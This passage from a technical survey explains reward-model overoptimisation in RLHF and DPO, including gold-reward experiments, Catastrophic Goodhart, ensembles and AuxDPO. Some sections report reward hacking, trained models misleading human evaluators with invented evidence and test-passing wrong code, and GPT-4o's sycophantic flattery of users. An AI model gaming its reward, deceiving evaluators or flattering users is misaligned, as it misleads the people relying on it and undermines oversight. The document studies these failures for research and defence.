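The error rarely shows up in the reference policy's own output. Among pairs of different responses sampled from that policy, the reward model scores the better one higher 96% of the time, because only 4% of such pairs include C.

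The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the proxy reward over β. Reducing β therefore has this effect:

| Policy | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL from reference | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Correlation of proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
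| β = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 2.31 | 1.56 | −0.16 | −0.95 |

The true reward peaks at 0.61 when β is about 0.64. When β is below about 0.36, the trained policy is worse than the reference policy, although the proxy reward is more than twice as high.

PPO in effect searches for responses that the reward model overestimates, and it finds C by sampling. A first batch of 512 responses contains about five copies of C, and they have the largest advantages in the batch. The update makes C more probable, so the next batch contains more copies. An underestimate usually does less damage, because a response that scores too low loses probability and the policy stops producing it.

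The last column of the table explains when the true reward turns. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\big[r_{\text{true}}\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}\big(r_{\text{proxy}},\, r_{\text{true}}\big)$$

so weakening the penalty helps as long as the two rewards rise and fall together under the current policy. A test on held-out pairs measures their agreement on responses like those in the dataset, which in this example means the first row. By β = 0.5, the policy produces C often enough to make the correlation negative.

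*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar example, in which a response with a 2% probability under the reference policy gets the highest reward because of a spurious feature.

### The gold reward experiments

To draw such a curve for a real run, researchers need the true reward at many points in training, and paying people to supply it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses. They kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in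 one experiment.

The gold reward rose and then fell, both with PPO and with best-of-N sampling. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone, as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 and best-of-60,000 a KL of 10. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

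$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Each method has its own coefficients $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors erase it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

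"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held in experiments up to N = 60,000. A formula fitted after seeing all the data would have been much weaker evidence.

**Reward-model size.** Larger proxies led to higher peaks and slower declines when the policy and number of labels were held constant. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same at every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

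With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, and larger models generally improved faster. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, which matters particularly when the labels are fixed.

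A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it performed better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about as large. These results cover only two policy sizes, but they suggest that a bigger policy doesn't exploit the reward model faster.

PPO also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, though PPO reached a higher peak.

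Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then delivers a fixed share of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real, so more optimisation still helps. The gold reward falls only if the errors depend on the kind of response. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to patterns that hold in the training data but not outside it, such as a link between length and quality.

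When a gold reward model replaces human raters, its labels are correct by definition, so the experiments can't show what happens when raters prefer the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues also used mostly default PPO settings and warn that the gold and proxy models may share errors.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall later appeared in quite different setups. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the usual disagreement among raters.

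*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that the proxy score can keep rising while the gold score falls when rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading each answer, replace the learned reward model. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on a harder outside test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap had widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell only a few points, so most of the widening came from proxy gains that did not improve the gold score. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

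*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against it can get high scores by apologising, without helping the user.

Training against a flawed reward model does not always lower the true reward in the end. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of best-of-N and similar methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which the true reward can rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it calls the rise and fall remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and suggests that too much training against a flawed scoring system will eventually lower real quality. In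 the three-response example, if C's true reward were 1.5, the reward model would still overrate it by half a point, but the policy's true reward would keep rising as β fell.

### When a KL penalty fails to protect

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately and found that it worked like early stopping. With a larger penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without a penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't make moving a given distance any safer, and β has to be large enough for the errors of the specific reward model in use.

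The penalty also offers little protection against errors on responses that the reference policy already produces often. Raising the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.58 resulted in a KL of 2.31, but raising that of a flattering or needlessly long response from 0.3 to 0.6 results in a KL of only 0.19. The biases most likely to be in the labels often favor responses that are already common.

In the worst case, the KL penalty doesn't help, however large its coefficient β is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and study how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target mean proxy reward and any positive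 limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its mean reward with very little KL by occasionally producing hugely overrated responses. Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, which gives a mean of 2. A policy that copies the reference policy 99% of the time, and otherwise picks responses scoring above 1,000, has a mean proxy reward of 22 and a KL of only 0.08. Picking responses above a million once in 100,000 times gives the same mean with a KL of 0.00015. In both cases nearly all of the output is unchanged, so people see almost no improvement. If the tail were light, with a probability of $e^{-x}$ of exceeding $x$, the first policy would gain about 10 in reward but have a KL of 9.9.

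The closed-form solution also fails when the tail is heavy, because its partition function, the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is then infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy's true reward then grows without bound. This result depends heavily on independence. In the three-response example, all the rewards lie between −1 and 2, so there is no tail, yet the optimum still ends up producing C. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate the independence assumption.

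They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and scores on random strings of tokens showed no clear sign of heavy tails in either model. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This failure is therefore more a theoretical possibility than an observed one, and a developer can rule it out by clipping the scores. Clipping does not prevent ordinary overoptimisation, which can occur without heavy tails.

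### More convincing, but no more correct

The gold reward experiments assume that somebody could recognise the decline. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so correctness didn't depend on opinion.

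For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they gave a reward of 1 to each program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which model they were judging.

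| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance on the questions, which each had two possible answers. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after PPO and spent slightly longer on the programs from the PPO model.

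The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

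When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. PPO could therefore improve the models, and the fault lay in the rewards. The study covers two tasks, tests people under a time limit, and uses a programming reward that only imitates human feedback. But its question-answering results come from an ordinary pipeline and source of preferences. If a team checks its policy with the same kind of quick human judgement that produced its labels, it may conclude that the policy has improved when it hasn't.

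### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial model showed a related failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

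OpenAI's explanation, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, is that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changing the weights can make flattery win even if neither signal changes. Suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the primary signal and +1 on user ratings, and another reply scores 0 on both. The flattering reply loses when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but wins when they are 0.4 and 0.6.

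The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that several changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to it when combined. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that offline evaluations missed the problem and OpenAI launched the model because A/B tests, in which users try different versions, were favourable.

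This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The evidence also isn't specific to PPO, since any method that optimises the same mixture of rewards would be pushed towards the same behaviour. It adds a larger-scale case to the laboratory evidence, one in which the faulty signal was new feedback from the people the model was meant to please.

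### Early stopping

The defence that takes the least compute is to end the run near the peak. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, stopping at step 240 would have saved 360 steps and given a better policy. In the three-response example, choosing β = 0.64 instead of 0.25 raises the true reward from −0.16 to 0.61.

The peak is hard to locate because the proxy reward keeps rising through it. A team can train a second reward model on the same pairs and watch its score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising against one reward model could fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data. A second model therefore reveals some overoptimisation, but not errors that both models share. Having people judge a few checkpoints is a better check and adds no labels to training, though it is subject to the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

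A KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also lower the gold reward. With one reward model and a quarter of the labels flipped, Coste and colleagues had to raise the penalty to 0.2, and the final gold reward was significantly lower.

### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues trained five and combined their scores in three ways. The first was the plain average. The second was the lowest of the five scores. The third was the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

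$$r(x,y) = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar r$ is their average. The second and third are pessimistic, meaning that they lower the reward where the models disagree. An average is not, because one model with a wildly high score can still pull it up.

Pessimism keeps the policy close to responses whose reward the labels determine, so it discourages other responses even when they are good. The three reward models from the previous section, which had learned to reward correctness, length and caution respectively, show this. All three give 1.5 to the answer the rater preferred, so its reward stays at 1.5. The long paragraph naming Zuma scores 0, 1.5 and 0. Its average is 0.5, its lowest score is 0, and its penalised average at λ = 0.5 is 0.25, so the policy has little reason to produce it. The short, correct answer "Cyril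 Ramaphosa" scores 1.5, 0 and 0, which gives the same average, lowest score and penalised average, so the policy has little reason to produce that either.

Coste and colleagues used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In best-of-N sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Neither pessimistic method overoptimised, even at N = 12,500, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

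PPO was harder to control. Pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01, one-twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. The benefit added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how much ensembles help. In this setup the gold model's labels were correct by definition, apart from random flips, so the reward models could not all inherit a bias from the raters. With real preferences they can, which is why ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues used the weaker, fine-tuning kind, which is also the kind most teams can afford.

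In the three-response example, a single reward model that scores C differently from the others can be enough to improve the policy. If the disagreement penalty lowers C's reward from 2 to 0.5, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 earns a true reward of 0.97 instead of −0.16. If every model scores C at 2, the penalty is zero and the true reward stays at −0.16.

Using five reward models, each the size of the policy, would raise PPO's memory use from 36 to 44 bytes per policy parameter and its arithmetic from about 20 to 28 operations per parameter per token. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this overhead by estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) groups ensembles with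 fresh preferences and different training objectives as methods that improve the proxy itself.

### Variance-reduced estimation

Pessimistic methods leave the reward models unchanged and lower their uncertain scores. Ye and colleagues instead use variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) to try to extract a more accurate model from the same labels, even when the assumed model of how people choose is wrong.

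It starts by training an auxiliary preference model, which is more flexible than the reward model. It can take two responses together and predict which one people will prefer, without giving either a score, so it can represent preference cycles. The reference policy then writes new pairs of responses, and the auxiliary model supplies their labels. The reward model, or a DPO policy, trains on a combination of three losses:

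$$\tilde L(\theta) = L_{\text{human labels}}(\theta) + \big[\,L_{\text{auxiliary, new pairs}}(\theta) - L_{\text{auxiliary, dataset pairs}}(\theta)\,\big]$$

If the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy, the two terms in brackets have the same average and cancel, so the training target stays the same. The terms correct for chance in which pairs ended up in the dataset, much as pollsters adjust a sample that contains too many young people. Ye and colleagues prove that this correction reduces the variance of the fitted parameters when the reward or preference model is misspecified, provided the auxiliary model is accurate enough. If the reward or preference model is correctly specified, the correction makes no difference in large samples.

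VRPO was compared with nine alternatives on HH-RLHF, using a GPT model as the judge. It won 78–81% of comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and 53–64% against Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels. On AlpacaEval 2, where each model faced the supervised starting model, the length-corrected win rates were 93.0% for VRPO, 92.2% for Dr. DPO and 83.9% for DPO. So, at least on AlpacaEval 2, Dr. DPO's simpler robust loss achieved most of VRPO's gain over DPO.

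The gain was smaller on Reddit summaries. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reference policy being different from the models that wrote the summaries. Teams that download a dataset usually face the same mismatch, since the responses may come from dozens of unknown models.

These main experiments fitted the policy directly and compared VRPO with supervised fine-tuning and eight DPO-type methods. They are good evidence that VRPO uses labels more efficiently, but they don't test whether PPO overoptimises a VRPO reward model less. VRPO also leaves the error from misspecification itself unchanged.

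### Fresh labels on current outputs

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare responses the policy now produces. In the three-response example, once the policy produces C 14% of the time, a new round of comparisons would include many Cs, and the reward model would learn that people dislike them.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If every stage follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

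$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

which exceeds the result of a single stage by $b\,d\log k$. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds would make the peak four times as high, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short. It also leaves $a$ unchanged, so the share of each gain that is lost to random noise stays the same.

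According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wolf and colleagues later found that repeatedly retraining reward models with updated feedback slowed overoptimisation, but that each further round improved performance less.

New labels also carry any bias in their source. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update were recent, plentiful and about the product's own responses, yet OpenAI thinks they made the model worse. The evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues would have approved many of the wrong answers that PPO had taught the model to defend.

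A team with a static dataset can't use this defence. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* offers a partial substitute, in which the reward model adapts during training to the policy's hidden states (the internal vectors it computes for each text). In one comparison, eight overoptimised responses had visibly different hidden states from eight normal ones. Such differences may reveal that the policy is producing unusual responses, but only new judgements can show whether people would like them.

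## Does training directly on the preference pairs avoid the harm?

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but it fits an implicit reward to the same labels, and that reward can also be wrong. With plentiful, accurate labels, DPO does at least as well as two-stage RLHF when only the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, and no better when only the policy is too limited to represent the optimal policy. Systematically biased labels harm both methods.

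### Four cases

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under ideal conditions, where people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, labels are unlimited, the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, and every training stage finds its exact optimum. The remaining errors come from limits on what the reward and policy networks can represent. They score each method by its final policy's mean true reward minus its KL penalty.

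| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent the optimum | two-stage RLHF is at least as good | either can be better |

The proofs use a small example with three responses, which can be thought of as a short answer, a medium one and a long one. People like the short and long answers equally, so each has a reward of 1. The medium answer has a reward of 0 because it is neither quick to read nor complete. The reference policy produces each answer a third of the time.

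Suppose a limited reward model can only score answers along a straight line by length, so the medium answer's score is always halfway between the other two. A limited policy has the same restriction on its log-ratios. A calculation at β = 0.1 gives these values, compared with 0.67 for the reference policy:

| Limited network | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
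| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If neither network is limited, the reward model learns the true reward and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that reward. Under the equivalence theorems, the same policy minimises the DPO loss.

Suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward model must be linear in answer length. It then can't fit labels in which the short and long answers tie and both beat the medium one. Any slope that ranks the short answer above the medium one also ranks the medium one above the long one, by the same amount, so the best fit is flat. All three answers then get the same reward, and the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference during reinforcement learning. DPO fits the unrestricted policy directly to the same labels and finds the optimal policy, which almost never gives the medium answer.

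If only the policy is limited, the reward model learns the correct scores. The policy can avoid the medium answer only by favouring one end of the line, so reinforcement learning makes it give the short answer (or the long one) almost every time. This policy lacks the variety of the true optimum but earns nearly the full reward. DPO doesn't find it because DPO's loss measures how well the policy's implied preferences match people's choices. A policy that always gives the short answer is a bad match for the tie between short and long, so DPO's best fit is again flat. RLHF has this advantage only when the penalty is fairly weak, because a very large β keeps both methods near the reference policy.

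DPO can still fail when trained on fresh samples with correct labels. Shi and colleagues raise the two good rewards to 12, set β to 1 and limit how far the policy can move. Online DPO still returns to the reference policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the RLHF objective. The calculated values are 8.0 for that policy and 9.9 for the best available policy.

### When both networks are limited

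If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and direct training on the preference pairs perform equally well, even though both learn the wrong reward. As in the equivalence theorems, both methods fit the same reward to the labels, so reinforcement learning brings no improvement.

Online DPO can beat both methods in this case. Shi and colleagues change the example's rewards to 24, 12 and 0 for the short, long and medium answers. Offline DPO compromises between all three pairs, and its policy has a value of about 15.6. Online DPO trains on more comparisons among the answers its policy produces most often, which push it further towards the short answer, and it reaches 20.3. These values are again calculated from the proof's setup. The labels on the new samples come from the true reward, which a team with a static dataset doesn't have.

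The more flexible network doesn't always lead to the better policy. In one construction, the reward model can represent only a single function, which wrongly scores the short answer above the long one. That error breaks the tie and moves the policy away from the medium answer. Two-stage RLHF reaches a value of 0.729, while DPO stays at 0.667 even though it fits the labels better.

In the opposite construction, a more flexible reward model fits the labels better than DPO does but exaggerates the difference between good and bad answers, so two-stage RLHF moves the policy too far. The resulting policy is worse than DPO's by about five millionths of a point, which is enough for the proof. This shows that a better reward model can lead to a worse policy, but it doesn't suggest that the loss is likely to be noticeable.

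These constructions show why a good fit to the labels can be misleading. Shi and colleagues derive a loss that would select the reward model leading to the best policy, provided that the policy can represent the optimum for every candidate reward. This loss is the squared error in the reward difference between two responses sampled from the final policy. The usual loss uses pairs from the dataset instead, and it compares probabilities, which hardly change once the reward gap is large. With a gap of 5, the predicted share of people choosing the better response is 99.3%, and with a gap of 8 it is 99.97%. Labels barely distinguish these predictions, but at β = 0.1, raising the gap from 5 to 8 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the better response rather than the worse one by e³⁰.

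A team can't know for certain which case it is in, because that would require knowing the true reward, but the relative sizes of the networks give some indication. A policy has to represent the value of every partial response, so Shi and colleagues expect it to fall short sooner than a reward model of the same size, which favours two-stage RLHF. If the reward model is much smaller than the policy, the case that favours DPO becomes more likely.

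### The test on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 10,000 training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the scores from an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. The adequate reward model was the true reward itself, and the limited one was the mostly frozen GPT-2 described earlier.

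Two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was limited. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. When neither network was limited, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4. The paper's theory also predicts this, because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective less closely when reward differences are large.

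The results match the theory, but they are weak evidence about training on a static preference dataset. The DPO runs were online, with exact preference probabilities for new samples computed from the true reward. In the runs with a limited reward model, DPO therefore had an advantage in information as well as in representation.

The RLHF runs also used a regression loss instead of PPO to make training more stable. Each result comes from three random seeds on one small model, with little tuning. A test closer to a team's situation would use the same human labels for offline DPO and for training a reward model, then vary the capacity of each network separately.

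Earlier studies provide only loose support. Shi and colleagues cite the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper as a case where DPO beat PPO because PPO had a weak reward model. But in that experiment DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

### How DPO can make a policy worse

In the example above, DPO leaves a limited policy unchanged. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also lower the true reward, even with unlimited labels from people who choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

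DPO searches for the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's real ones. When no available policy matches every pair, it has to compromise, and pairs with more labels count for more. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, DPO chooses

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\beta} \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p^r_{ij}\big)$$

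where $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability of preferring $i$ to $j$, and $p^r_{ij}$ is the probability that the reward $r$ predicts. If the set contains the true reward, up to a constant, the counts don't affect the answer. Otherwise they can determine which response the policy favours.

In a simple example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 2. A positive θ favours the first response, and a negative θ favours the second, which has the highest reward.

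Suppose nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first by one point of reward, and the policy's implicit reward is βθ higher for the first than for the third. At β = 1, the best fit approaches θ = 1 as the share of these comparisons approaches 100%. Fitting these labels makes the first response more likely, but because the policy has only one parameter, it also makes the second response less likely.

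| Most common comparison | θ | Probability of first response | Probability of second response | Probability of third response | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| All equally common | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| First and second | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Second and third | −2.00 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 |

These figures are calculations at β = 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, where a linear approximation to the implicit reward is accurate. In both cases, the best response loses probability and the mean reward falls.

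Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward would give θ ≈ −1 and a mean reward of about 2.42. The policy in the last row of the table has a higher mean reward, but it is so far from the reference policy that its value after the KL penalty is lower. DPO would reach the RLHF optimum only if the mix of comparisons happened to be right.

RLHF's advantage here depends on its reward model. The dataset needs enough labels on the rarer pairs to establish that the second response is the best. The reward model must also be able to represent all three scores. If it had the same restriction as the policy, it would score the responses 1, −1 and 0, and reinforcement learning would produce the same bad policy as DPO.

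This failure is more severe than likelihood displacement because DPO here reverses the order of the two best responses. It happens even though coverage is good, in that no policy can make any response more than three times as probable as the reference policy does. The coverage theorem of Song and colleagues doesn't rule out this failure because it assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the dataset's responses.

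A team that downloads a dataset rarely chooses which kinds of responses its pairs compare. If most pairs contrast a decent answer with a terrible one, adding more of them won't teach a limited policy to distinguish decent answers from excellent ones. Rebalancing the pairs could help, but only if the team knows which comparisons matter.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers can explain differences in reward that the policy can't express, so that the policy doesn't have to distort its probabilities to account for them. In the notation used for DPO's variants, where $h$ is the difference in log-ratios, the loss on a pair is

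$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

Without a restriction, the added numbers could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises combinations of δ that would change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy. The penalty is the squared length of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\delta_{w,i}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i) + \delta_{l,i}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\Big)$$

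multiplied by a coefficient λ. The team discards the added numbers after training.

In the example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the restriction forces the first two responses to have the same δ, while the third can have its own. The comparison between the first two then determines θ, and δ accounts for how far both are above the third. At β = 1, θ is −0.5 for any mix of comparisons that includes some labels for every pair, and the mean reward rises to 2.20. This removes the reversal, but θ is only half of its value at the RLHF optimum, about −1, because AuxDPO's correction is exact only as β becomes large.

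The main experiments trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or preference pairs built from 80% of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The most useful measure is the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's own answers on MMLU-Pro. DPOP is a variant of DPO intended to keep preferred responses probable.

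| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback (%) | Accuracy after benchmark pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

The untrained model scored 25.4%. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. AuxDPO also beat DPO in all twelve tests of whether the trained models gave the better of two prepared responses a higher score, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them.

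AuxDPO's gains are large, but the experiments don't establish that it works for the reason its theory gives. If a model has more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients in the penalty can all be linearly independent. Then only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. In practice the penalty is soft, so δ can still account for part of the labels, and some of the gain may come from reducing the influence of noisy pairs. The main results also omit PPO and mostly concern questions with right answers, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap with RLHF on human preferences.

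### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate proxy reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and SLiC (an older offline method with a margin loss), and varied how far each policy could move from the reference policy.

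As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold reward did when Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned reward model. Quality often began to fall before the first pass over the data ended. A team that trains offline therefore needs to choose β and the stopping point as carefully as one using PPO.

In the three-response example from the previous section, B was the best response, but the reward model scored C highest, even though C was rare and the worst of the three. If DPO's implicit reward has the same error, DPO's policy matches the RLHF optimum at every β, so it produces C just as often, although DPO does no sampling during training.

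In practice, DPO may avoid some errors that PPO would find by sampling, because DPO changes C's probability only as a side effect of fitting the labelled responses. But DPO can also raise the probability of bad responses that a separate reward model would have scored correctly.

### A stronger penalty on large ratios

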